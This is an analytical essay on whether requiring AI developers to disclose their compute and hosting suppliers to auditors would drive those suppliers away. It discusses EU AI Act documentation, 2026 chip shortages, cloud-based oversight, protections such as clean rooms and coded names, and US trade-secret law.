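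The lists don't show every supplier of compute to developers. SpaceX is missing from the July copy of Anthropic's list, although Anthropic was already using a SpaceX data centre. Anthropic may not have been processing customers' personal data there, or may have had some other reason to think SpaceX didn't count as a subprocessor. A supplier used only to train models might never need to be on a list.

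Anthropic's list names 20 companies, none of them as the owner or operator of a building. The GDPR gives a developer little reason to list a hosting provider, because a hosting provider doesn't normally process the data on its tenants' machines. Anyone can already look up the cloud providers that serve Claude and ChatGPT, so an audit would add almost nothing to p, the chance of exposure, for them. It could raise p for hosting providers and for suppliers used only in training.

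### What the EU AI Act asks about compute

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build products on the models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a standard form for this documentation. The form covers compute in some detail but has no field for the names of cloud or hosting providers.

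| Item on the form | European AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Exact days, and days of use for each type of chip | A range, such as 3–6 months | Not given |
| Training compute | Number of operations, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude only | Not given |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | Not given |
| Hardware needed to run the model | Not given | Not given | Yes |
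| Names of compute suppliers | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, can roughly check a developer's declared training compute without knowing its suppliers' names. One of the form's examples is 400,000 days of use on Nvidia A100 chips and 200,000 on H100s, which at peak perform roughly 3 × 10^14 and 10^15 operations a second respectively. At 40% of peak, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which officials could compare with the declared figure. Like compute accounting, this check would not reveal a data centre that the developer had left out.

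If a developer can't estimate the energy used in training because a compute or hardware provider won't share the necessary data, the form also lets it write "N/A" and say what kind of information is missing. The supplier can therefore keep the data private without losing its customer, though the documentation will be incomplete.

Officials get information from the form only on request. The AI Office has to ask for specific items, state its legal basis and purpose, and limit the request to what is strictly necessary. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. Companies building on the model get their part without a request from officials, but that part doesn't include the training compute. The code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the documentation but doesn't require them to.

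Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who receives information from the form to keep it confidential, including trade secrets and confidential business information, and to protect it against cyberattacks. The wording isn't limited to the developer's secrets, so it also seems to cover a host's. The Illinois law's redaction rules don't go that far.

The AI Office could still learn suppliers' names, because it may request additional information that it needs for its work. Its powers to request information were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The most likely source of names would be the internal registry of places storing unreleased weights, which the code's safety and security chapter calls for. That registry would probably include data centres that appear on no public list, and Article 78 would apply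 to it if the AI Office requested and received it.

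## What losing a supplier does to compute and to oversight

If naming a supplier to auditors did drive it away, the harm would depend on which customers it dropped. It could drop only the developer that named it, every developer that faces an audit, or all its AI customers. The developer that named it would be short of compute in all three cases, but the total compute available for AI would fall only in the third.

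### Three kinds of exit

A supplier that drops one developer still has its chips, and often the loans that paid for them, so it will look for another customer. SpaceX is in a similar position, although there the customer is leaving. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on falling chip rents, reported that Anthropic is letting its lease on some 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip, run out. SpaceX hopes to re-let them from early 2027 for roughly $5 an hour each, below the market rate of $6.53. If all 50,000 ran around the clock, the difference would be about $56 million a month, so a supplier can replace a large tenant but may have to accept less.

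A supplier that leaves one audited developer may well rent its chips to another. Google already pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026). If SpaceX moved chips from Anthropic to Google, Anthropic would have to find replacements, but an audited company would probably still be using the chips.

A supplier that wanted to avoid auditors entirely would have to turn away every large frontier developer. Its chips would then go to startups, businesses that run existing models, or foreign developers outside the reach of US audit laws. This would be the worst outcome for oversight, because compute would move from customers with auditors to customers without them. It would also be expensive for the supplier, since the audited developers include some of the biggest buyers. Other large customers may be hard to find. *The Pump Before the Dump*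 (Waters, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Microsoft is cutting its neocloud suppliers down to a few. Since November, data centres abroad have also needed a US licence to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

A supplier that leaves AI altogether reduces the supply of compute, but often by less than it seems. If a hosting provider went back to mining cryptocurrency, its tenant would normally keep the chips and could move them to another building. AI would lose the floor space and the power connection, which matters only while those are scarcer than chips. A cloud provider that quit would probably sell its chips to a competitor. Losing a major chip manufacturer would be far worse, and Anthropic's prospectus lists its dependence on TSMC as a significant vulnerability, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But TSMC is already widely known to make AI chips,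 so an audit could hardly expose it.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 1,000 units of compute and that one supplier provides 150 of them. The supplier must give three months' notice, and the developer needs twelve months from the day it gets the notice to find and install a replacement. It therefore does without 150 units for nine months and loses 1,350 unit-months. Its normal total for the year is 12,000 unit-months, so it has lost about 11%. In general,

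lost compute = (units supplied − spare units) × (months to replace − months of notice)

and the loss is zero if either bracket is zero or less. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Calculation | Unit-months lost | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 × 9 | 1,350 | 11.3% |
| Six months' notice | 150 × 6 | 900 | 7.5% |
| 50 spare units | 100 × 9 | 900 | 7.5% |
| Half the replacement arrives after six months | 150 × 3 + 75 × 6 | 900 | 7.5% |
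| The supplier provides only 50 units | 50 × 9 | 450 | 3.8% |
| Replacement takes three months | 150 × 0 | 0 | 0% |

Keeping 50 units idle for a year in case a supplier leaves uses up 600 unit-months to save 450, so the developer would lose compute overall even if it knew the supplier would leave. It would do better to have work that can wait, such as low-priority experiments, and stop that work when a supplier leaves. Longer notice uses none of the developer's compute, but the supplier may charge more for it. The three months in the example match SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic, which either side can end on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

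Using several suppliers limits the loss only if they leave for different reasons. An audit law would expose all of a developer's suppliers at about the same time. If three suppliers of 50 units each left together, the developer would lose as much as if it had relied on one supplier of 150 units and that supplier had left.

The effect of losing compute also depends on what it was used for, which the percentages don't show. A large training run needs many connected chips, so losing 150 units from the cluster could stop the run. Losing 150 units spread across data centres used to answer customers' questions would instead slow the service or force the developer to ration it.

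Developers faced such shortages in spring 2026, when demand rose faster than supply. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026), summarising The Wall Street Journal, reported that the service through which other companies use Claude was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to April 8. That is nearly 23 hours of downtime, compared with about 13 minutes at the 99.99% that established cloud providers usually manage. One software company switched to OpenAI because of the outages. OpenAI was also short of compute and decided to close its video app, Sora, partly to free up chips. No supplier had left either company, but a developer that lost 15% of its compute would face the same choices.

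### How long replacement took in 2026

In 2026, the wait for replacement compute would have been less than twelve months for some purchases and far longer for others. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that half the cloud providers it asked had no Nvidia H100 or H200 chips available, even for an order of 64. Customers had already booked everything due to come online until August or September. A developer that lost a supplier that month would have had to wait four or five months for newly installed chips, unless another customer gave some up.

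Large orders placed with the biggest cloud companies take longer to fill. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in November that the company's large blocks of committed capacity were largely sold out through 2027 and that it had already allocated part of 2028. A developer asking Amazon for such a block today might therefore wait more than a year. Amazon holds some capacity back for customers who rent by the hour, but engineers complained of trouble getting even ordinary servers that way.

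Buying new chips doesn't avoid the wait. Every high-end AI chip from Nvidia and AMD needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. AI Central reported in July that TSMC had sold out of this capacity through the end of the year, with waits into 2027. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), an analyst at the research firm Omdia said memory and other components were also in short supply.

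Constructing a new building is the slowest way to replace lost capacity. Large transformers, which connect a data centre's power supply to the grid, take nearly three years to arrive, and two leading makers of gas turbines have sold their production through 2029, according to Tunguz's *The AI Cost Stack*. So if a developer lost a hosting provider and no finished building had room for its chips, the replacement could take three years or more. In the example, with three months' notice, the developer would be without 150 units for at least 33 months.

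The quickest way to replace a lost supplier's compute is to rent chips that are already running. Anthropic's purchase from SpaceX, one of the largest ever made, will have taken about seven months from the first agreement to full delivery if it keeps to the schedule in the prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But few suppliers have that much to rent out.

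The market has also loosened in the past few weeks. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". NOWnews' summary of that report, *AI算力市場變天？*, said that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30–40%, according to one executive, and that sellers were offering faster delivery. At a trading event for chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that manufacturers will ship 23.3 million new AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026.

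It is too early to call this a glut. According to TechCrunch reporting summarised in World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, several price indices have stayed fairly stable, so the chips may just be poorly distributed among buyers. But those indices draw mostly on neoclouds and reflect the largest cloud companies, which dominate demand, less well. A developer that needs a few thousand chips can probably get them within weeks now, while one that needs a hundred thousand in one place might still wait a year.

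A developer can widen its search by accepting a different type of chip, but then its engineers have to adapt the software. Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium have different programming tools, and code tuned for one can run slowly on another until someone reworks it. Anthropic already uses all three, so it has done much of this work. A developer that has only used Nvidia chips might find it cheaper to wait for more of them.

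Chip scarcity affects suppliers as well as developers, so suppliers are most likely to leave when their exit does the most damage. In a shortage, a supplier can drop a developer and rent the chips to someone else almost at once, while the developer may need a year to replace them. When chips are plentiful, the developer can recover quickly, and the supplier risks being left with idle machines and loan payments. If the recent fall in rents continues, the objection that suppliers will withdraw will get weaker, because they will have more to lose by leaving and developers will be able to replace them faster.

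### What cloud providers could do for oversight

When a cloud provider leaves, the developer loses compute and governments may lose a way to oversee the developer. Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments could use cloud providers to regulate AI, much as they use banks to fight money laundering. Only a few firms can supply enough compute for a frontier model, and each typically serves several developers, so officials would have few companies to deal with. The paper proposed four roles for cloud providers.

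| Role | What the provider would do | How feasible it was in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing systems | Guard the buildings, hardware and networks that hold models | Good enough against opportunists but not well-funded experts |
| Keeping records | Store data on who used how much compute | Highly feasible, since most of it is needed for billing |
| Verifying | Check who a customer is, whether it is training a large model, and how much compute it uses | Likely feasible, except for details of the code and data |
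| Enforcing | Cut off customers that break the rules | Easy for a whole account, not possible for a single model |

Cloud providers already secure their data centres because customers expect it, but a US attempt to make this a legal duty failed. A January 2025 chip-export rule set security requirements for approved data centres, to begin in January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and withdrew it last month, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Record keeping is in much the same position, because proposed rules requiring cloud firms to report on large training runs never took effect.

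Verification and enforcement have gone furthest. The remote-access rule of November 2026 gives foreign data centres that want American chips a strong reason to check who their customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises them to add up what each group of related customers uses across linked sites, and to write rights to audit, suspend and terminate into their contracts. This is close to the verification and enforcement that Heim and colleagues had in mind, but it is meant to catch Chinese companies and doesn't check whether an American developer follows its safety rules.

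One reason for the slow progress is privacy. *Governing Through the Cloud* warned that its proposals could expose confidential information, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that a Washington think tank judged identity checks on cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues had already argued that their scheme would apply only to the few companies able to build frontier models, while privacy laws mainly protect individuals. This is a good answer for training runs but a weaker one for monitoring how people use finished models, where the provider's data would reveal more about individuals.

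No one has required cloud providers to take on most of these duties for AI safety, so losing one reduces oversight less today than the 2024 paper might suggest. The developer's auditor would mainly lose a well-guarded site and usage records that the developer didn't write itself.

### Where the developer goes next

The effect on oversight depends on what replaces the supplier. A cloud provider's records cover only its own systems, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, so if the developer moves to its own data centres, the auditor would have to rely on the developer's logs. However, the old records may not have been very independent. Heim and colleagues warned that a provider with close financial ties to a developer has unusually strong incentives to help it report falsely. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, so an auditor would lose a more independent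 source of records if Anthropic left a neocloud with no stake in it than if it left Amazon or Google.

Some outside evidence can remain after the move. In a programme like Anthropic Direct, the company running the building sees how much electricity the chips draw, but not what they compute. Large training runs use a lot of power for long periods, in a pattern that *Hardware-Level Governance* describes as distinctive. The host's meter readings could therefore help an auditor confirm when a large run took place. Security might even improve, since fewer people from other companies would work near the weights. Habryka was worried about such outsiders when he complained about data-centre executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

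Moving to a less careful host is worse. A developer that has just lost 15% of its compute has a strong reason to accept any host with spare chips, and some of those hosts are short of money. Waters reported that Nscale's debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion three months later, and that the company said it needed more cash. Debt gives a host a reason to put off spending on security, though an indebted host isn't necessarily careless. Illinois audits will be yearly, so if a developer moved weights to a badly guarded building just after an audit, nearly a year could pass before an auditor inspected the building.

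The developer might also replace one large supplier with several small ones, each of which would see only a fraction of its work. *Hardware-Level Governance* describes Egan and Heim's proposal for this problem. Each provider would add up the hours a customer uses its chips and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. If the warning came at 5% of 10^26 operations, all ten providers in the earlier example of a divided training run would have raised one, because each had supplied 10%.

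Heim and colleagues worried most that strict rules in one country would push customers and providers to countries with looser ones. An audit law like the one in Illinois is less exposed to this because it puts the duty on the developer, not the data centre. A developer that moved its chips abroad would still have to show its records to its auditor. But the auditor might find it harder to visit the data centre, and the local government might have its own ways to get the model weights. Heim and colleagues give the example of a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to help the country's intelligence services.

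Moving abroad may not hide much from the US government either. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Katten notes that chips going to American companies there are exempt, but that the exporter must report them every month. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose the chips they import and the power they use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

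### Whether some departures would help

Defenders of audits can reply that a developer may be better off without a supplier that leaves to avoid being identified, which is convincing when the supplier has something to hide. A host that had concealed a break-in, or that secretly rented chips to companies under US sanctions, would have good reason to avoid an auditor, and the developer's weights would be safer without it. Several of the pharmacies that sold execution drugs had poor inspection records, so secrecy can protect bad suppliers.

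However, if the host had already let someone copy the weights, its departure would not undo the theft, and the auditor might never learn of it. An auditor could guard against this by asking about suppliers that left during the year as well as current ones. The host would also take its bad practices to its next customer, who might have no auditor.

Losing a supplier that fears only publicity brings no benefit. A well-run host might leave because its neighbours or another tenant dislike AI. The developer would then lose a host with sound security and might end up with a worse one.

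From outside, a supplier with something to hide looks the same as one protecting its customers' confidentiality, because each refuses to be named. The US remote-access rule treats a data centre's silence about its customers as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That may be reasonable when the danger is chips reaching a military rival, but it would be harsh on a host that had promised its tenants confidentiality.

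A refusal is stronger evidence that a supplier has something to hide when few innocent suppliers also refuse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of hosts have something to hide and 60% of those would leave rather than face an auditor, while 10% of the others would leave for fear of publicity. Out of 1,000 hosts, 30 would leave with something to hide and 95 without, so only 24% of the departures would be welcome. Better confidentiality would do little to reassure the hosts with something to hide, because they fear the auditor. But if it cut the departure rate among the others from 10% to 1%, only about 10 of them would leave, and roughly three-quarters of all departing hosts would have something to hide.

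## Ways to tell auditors who the suppliers are and protect the names

An auditor can learn a supplier's name without the public learning it, and several protections make that easier. Most of them address the second step of the objection, in which the name spreads beyond the auditor. Coded names can also block the first step, because the auditor may never learn the name. Illinois lets developers impose some of these protections but doesn't require any, so suppliers there would have to bargain for them. Each protection also weakens the audit in some way.

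### Reading the records on the developer's premises

Under this arrangement, the auditor reads hosting contracts, site lists and entry logs in a room at the developer's offices, or on a laptop that the developer issues and monitors, and takes no copies away. Brundage and colleagues compare this to mergers, in which a company considering buying another sends a "clean team" to study its secrets in an isolated "clean room". The team's members stay out of decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict of interest. In an audit, a clean team of two could read the hosting contracts and tell their colleagues only whether the security terms were good enough.

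A host's name is less likely to leak if fewer people know it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person who knows the name has a 0.5% chance of leaking it. With ten such people, the chance of a leak would be about 5%, the level at which the small host in the earlier example left. With six it would be just under 3%, the most that host would accept, and with two it would be about 1%. This calculation assumes that people leak independently. A hacker who broke into the auditor's files would get every name at once, but on-premises review also prevents this because the auditor keeps no files.

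These restrictions weaken oversight by leaving a thinner record. Brundage and colleagues want a second auditor to be able to repeat the key steps of an audit, which is difficult if the first one left without notes and the developer has since reorganised its files. Sealed working papers kept on site would help. By monitoring an auditor's laptop, the developer can also see which sites interest the auditor and could warn a host before a visit. Brundage and colleagues would stop developers from watching auditors test models, and the same rule could cover auditors reading documents.

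### The RUSI framework

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, ran a taskforce, supported by Google, on how to let outside evaluators examine AI models safely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports the results, which draw on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. The framework is about testing models, not checking suppliers, but it rates the risks of giving evaluators access to a developer's computing infrastructure, including its servers, networks, power and cooling.

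Hurel and colleagues rate two risks as high, stolen login details and access that continues after the evaluation ends. They rate theft of the model, tampering and accidental exposure as medium, and call all these ratings indicative. Most of the ratings concern people who can get into the machines. An auditor who reads a list of hosts needs no login, so naming a supplier is probably much safer than giving the auditor an account on the supplier's systems.

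The framework sorts its protections into technical, procedural and contractual ones. For example, to keep access from lasting too long, it recommends logins that expire automatically, a checklist for the end of the evaluation, and a contract with an end date. It recommends that evaluators ask only for what their task requires, and that developers make it technically hard to take more. For suppliers' names, this would mean that the auditor gets a host's name only when a check depends on it.

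Accidental leaks matter as much as espionage. Hurel and colleagues cite a Business Insider report that an Anthropic contractor had left open a folder of guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's AI. There was no evidence that anyone had misused it. A list of compute suppliers could leak in the same way, so p, the chance that a name gets out, depends partly on how carefully the auditor's contractors store their files.

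The framework gives suppliers no role. It assigns each protection to the developer, or to the developer and evaluator together. That is reasonable when the secret is the developer's model, but a host that wants its name kept secret would have to trust two other companies to protect it.

### Penalties for leaks

Brundage and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements, liability for breaches and professional sanctions for auditors who mishandle information. Penalties make leaks less likely, which addresses the second step of the objection. If the penalties are paid to the supplier, they also reduce L, its loss from a leak, which addresses the third and fourth steps.

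The small host in the example had a 5% chance of exposure, which would lose it $30 million, and $1 million of profit. If it could collect $12 million from whoever leaked its name, its net loss from exposure would be $18 million. Its expected cost, including $0.1 million for the audit, would then be $1 million, equal to its profit, and it would stay. If the host could prove who was responsible only half the time, it would need to collect $24 million in those cases. Proving who leaked the name would often be hard, since the developer's staff, the host's lenders and its builders may all know it.

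Few auditors could pay $24 million, many times the typical audit fee, so they would need insurance. Brundage and colleagues already worry that auditors face legal risks out of proportion to their fees and may turn down the riskiest systems, where an outside check is most valuable. They propose a legal "safe harbor" for auditors who act in good faith and don't misuse sensitive information, so an auditor who leaked a name would lose that protection.

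Losing a licence to audit may be a better penalty than very large damages, because it threatens careless auditors without making every audit more expensive. This penalty requires a body that can grant and withdraw licences, and Brundage and colleagues propose one modelled on the US board that oversees financial auditors. Whatever the penalty, the duty of secrecy needs an exception for serious danger. Otherwise, an auditor who found that a host had left model weights unguarded might hesitate to tell officials where the weights were.

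The supplier should also be a party to the agreement, because a developer may not want a public quarrel with its own auditor.

### Coded names with the key held elsewhere

A developer could replace each supplier's name with a label, such as "Host 7", in everything the auditor reads. The auditor could still compare Host 7's entry logs with the list of people the developer has vetted, read the security clauses in its contract and add its chips to the compute total. For a check that needs the real name, such as a search for earlier break-ins, the auditor would ask whoever holds the list matching labels to names. That person could give the name to one member of the audit team, or run the check and report the result.

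| Keyholder | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nobody new learns the names | It could leave out a host or give one host two labels |
| Regulator | It may have legal power to demand the full list | It may share the names with other agencies |
| Neutral third party | It has no other use for the names | It has no power over the developer |

The Pentagon's order against Anthropic's suppliers is a reason to prefer a neutral party, at least for hosts that fear the government. But a neutral party's list of the buildings where several developers keep their weights would be an attractive target for hackers. Splitting the list would reduce this risk, for example by giving one organisation the encrypted names and another the decryption key.

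The keyholder also has to make sure the list is complete. It could compare the labels with the developer's payments, since the accounts should show every company the developer pays for compute. This would catch a missing cloud provider but not always a missing host. In Nueces County, for example, Anthropic buys its compute from Lambda, so its payments might not reveal the host, Hut 8.

Codes work best when auditors only check documents. An auditor who visits a building learns whose it is, and a code doesn't hide much if the contract describes a 352-megawatt site on the Texas coast. A code that hides a supplier's name can also hide its bad record, as the code M7 did for Missouri's execution-drug supplier.

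Brundage and colleagues mention another approach, in which an AI system analyses material too sensitive for the auditor to see and reports only a summary. For example, an AI could read a hundred hosting contracts and list the labels of those that lack a security clause. The auditor would have to trust the AI's reading and would need some way to know that the developer had supplied the real contracts.

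### Reporting by category or region

The auditor can know every name and still write a report that describes suppliers only in general terms. For example, the auditor might report that the developer uses four hosting providers in three US states and that one of them failed a check on visitor logs. This addresses the second step without limiting the auditor's own access.

How well a description protects a supplier's identity depends on how many companies fit it. "A hosting provider in Texas" protects a host fairly well, but "a hosting provider with over 300 megawatts in Nueces County" probably identifies it. Statistics agencies often refuse to publish figures for groups below a minimum size for the same reason. An audit report could follow a similar rule and widen the region until at least five companies fit the description.

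When reports leave out suppliers' names, residents can't tell whether the host that failed is the one next door, and another developer can't tell whether it uses the same host. Officials reading two reports wouldn't know that the same badly guarded building appeared in both. If all auditors used the same code for each host, officials could spot this without learning the name, though a code that appears in many reports also gives readers more clues to the host's identity.

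### Notice and a right to ask for redaction

A supplier that is warned before its name comes out can ask a court to stop the release, as Amazon could have done under its agreement with Pima County. It can also tell its lenders, neighbours and other customers itself. A host that explains its contract first may keep customers who would have been angry to read about it in a newspaper.

The main drawback is delay. Ten days' notice would fit within the 30 days that Illinois gives a developer to publish its audit report, but a court case might take longer. Notice of an inspection is more harmful than notice of publication, because a careless host could use the warning to tidy its records. A sensible rule would require notice only before names are released, and would not delay an urgent report that someone had stolen model weights.

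A right to request redaction goes further, letting the supplier read the passages about itself, mark what it wants removed and give its reasons. Someone else would have to decide, because a supplier with poor security would want to remove the evidence along with its name. Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration when people disagree about redactions. The arbitrator could let a host remove its name and address but not the finding that its doors were unlocked.

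The confidentiality duty in Article 78 of the EU's AI Act already protects both suppliers' and developers' secrets, and the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would let very large developers redact other companies' trade secrets. Neither gives suppliers a say in what is redacted from an audit report.

### Refused access and shared auditors

A developer might refuse to name a host even under these protections. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite two financial auditing standards as models. Under those standards, an auditor who can't get enough evidence normally qualifies the audit opinion or declines to give one, which is milder than assuming the missing evidence is damaging. An AI auditor might write that it could not confirm who had access to the weights at one site, without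 accusing the developer of hiding a theft.

It is hard to decide whether a promise of secrecy to a supplier is adequate justification for withholding information. If it always were, a developer could avoid any awkward check by signing a contract that forbade disclosure, but if it never were, auditors would penalise developers for keeping ordinary promises. Coded names can help auditors distinguish the two cases. A developer that offers the host's records under a coded name has a good reason to withhold the real name, while one that won't show the records at all has a much weaker reason.

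Adverse inferences can themselves make a developer lose suppliers. A developer that expects a bad audit opinion has a reason to drop a host that insists on complete secrecy, and would then lose that host's compute. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle access disputes quickly, which could prevent some of these losses.

Rival developers may also share an auditor, which Brundage and colleagues note can raise concerns about information passing between them. If one developer learned what another pays a host, the host could lose its bargaining position even if its name never became public. A separate clean team for each client would help if the auditor has enough staff. But sharing an auditor could also benefit suppliers, because one inspection of a building could serve every developer that rents space there, which would reduce C, the cost of being audited.

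### Suppliers who stay but say little

Suppliers have options between full disclosure and leaving. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied companies that sell AI systems to American local governments. These vendors fill in a "FactSheet" of 23 open questions, which a coalition of public agencies designed to help officials judge what they are buying. The researchers interviewed 19 people, nine of them from vendors, and scored 39 completed FactSheets.

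The vendors explained well enough what their products were for, but were much vaguer about how they had built and tested them. On training data, 22 of the 39 FactSheets got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". In 21 of them, the vendor gave no performance results.

One reason was that vendors feared publicity through public-records laws. One told the researchers that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the Freedom of Information Act, and that answers could end up with a competitor. Vendors also treated the form as an advertisement, because the coalition publishes many of the completed sheets for possible buyers to search. Using an auditor bound to secrecy would remove most of the first reason and all of the second.

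Secrecy would help less with a third reason, which is that some suppliers don't have the information. Many vendors build on models from larger companies, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and don't know what data went into them. Kuehnert and colleagues found that these vendors often couldn't answer even when they were willing to. Compute suppliers also depend on other companies. Lambda might be willing to help Anthropic's auditor but know little about who guards Hut 8's building, or its own contract might forbid it to say. The developer would need contracts that pass the duty to cooperate down to each subcontractor.

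The study can't show whether disclosure rules drove other vendors away, because it covers companies that were already taking part. It does suggest that trust changes what people say. One official said a vendor had done its best with the form because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew the agency wasn't trying to catch it out. An auditor can also ask follow-up questions, which isn't possible with a form alone. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend combining such documents with independent audits and tests.

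### xAI's challenge and the law of trade secrets

US law also limits how far a government can force companies to reveal their secrets. The main AI case concerns training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they trained on. According to *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026), the summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets. It therefore resembles a public list of suppliers, but of data instead of compute.

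xAI, Elon Musk's AI business, sued to block the law. SoylentNews' *Musk can't convince judge public doesn't care about where AI training data* quotes its argument that if OpenAI discovered that xAI was using an important dataset, OpenAI "would almost certainly acquire that dataset". A developer could say the same about a good host, since rivals might outbid it for the space. But a bidding war would hurt the developer and help the host, so this is a reason for developers to want secrecy and not a reason for suppliers to leave.

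The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property of this kind. xAI made two versions of the claim. One was that California was simply appropriating its secrets, and Hattingh knows of no company that has won a trade-secret case on that theory. The other was that the law interfered with the secrets so severely that it amounted to a taking. To decide that, courts weigh three things:

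- the economic damage to the owner
- the character of the government's action, including its public purpose
- whether the owner could reasonably have expected, when it invested, that the law would protect the secret

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026), he accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, which made it harder to see what xAI stood to lose. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the judge as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but that was apparently not enough for him to block the law immediately.

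xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judges seemed sceptical at the hearing on November 18 and mentioned the court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate reporting, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. There is no report of a decision yet.

The drug-price ruling is the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon makes drug companies report pricing information to a state agency, which may publish their trade secrets only if that serves the public interest. The court rejected the industry's claim that the law was a taking on its face, finding that none of the three factors supported it. One judge, who dissented on free speech, agreed that the claim failed because Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception, so companies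 could not have counted on absolute secrecy. PhRMA (2026), the industry's trade group, asked the Supreme Court to step in, arguing that under this reasoning a drug company could never bring a takings claim over its trade secrets.

The climate ruling helps companies more. California had ordered large companies to publish their own greenhouse-gas emissions and those of their suppliers and customers. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that on November 9 the court voted two to one to allow the requirement for companies' own emissions, while the dissenting judge would have blocked both requirements. The court found that the requirement for suppliers' and customers' emissions probably violated the First Amendment, because those emissions were too loosely connected to the reporting company's own business. A law that made developers publish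 facts about their hosts' security might meet the same objection. A requirement to name suppliers would be easier to defend, since the developer itself signed the contracts with them.

These cases are mostly about publication, which is legally different from telling an auditor who is bound to confidentiality. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, as Hattingh points out, but telling someone who must keep it confidential does not. Companies show secrets to their financial auditors and to possible buyers under such terms. In the Oregon case, the takings claim was about the state's power to publish secrets, not its power to collect them. Hattingh suggests that giving information about AI training data to regulators instead of the public might meet part of the public's interest in it.

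The three factors mostly favour the state when applied to an audit law like the one in Illinois. The economic damage is small as long as the auditor keeps the names secret, and preventing catastrophic harm is a strong public purpose. A host's expectations depend on when it signed its lease. A host that signed after Illinois passed its law in July 2026 could hardly claim that the audits were a surprise, but one with a 15-year lease from 2025 has a better argument. A law that promised secrecy and later withdrew it would be the hardest to defend. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court thought a taking was possible for data that companies had handed over while federal law guaranteed confidentiality.

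The Constitution restrains governments, so it offers a supplier little help if a private auditor leaks the supplier's name. The supplier would have to sue under its contract or under trade-secret law, and a trade-secret claim would require it to prove that its name was a trade secret.

### What secrecy can hide

Critics of audit confidentiality argue that outsiders can't tell whether information needs to be secret or whether secrecy just suits the developer. Hattingh found it difficult to judge how valuable xAI's information was, or whether the law would expose it, because it remained undisclosed. Readers of an audit report likewise can't tell whether the developer blacked out a passage to protect a host worried about being named or to hide a security flaw.

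Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, argue that companies have a long record of exaggerating the harm of disclosure. Food makers resisted nutrition labels for decades, and drug companies called the disclosures required after the thalidomide disaster overreach. They also point out that the public knows a widely used set of training images contained child sexual abuse material only because outside researchers could inspect it. Disclosing names only to auditors loses the chance for this kind of discovery, because a journalist or former customer who recognised a host's name might know something about it that the auditor never thought to ask.

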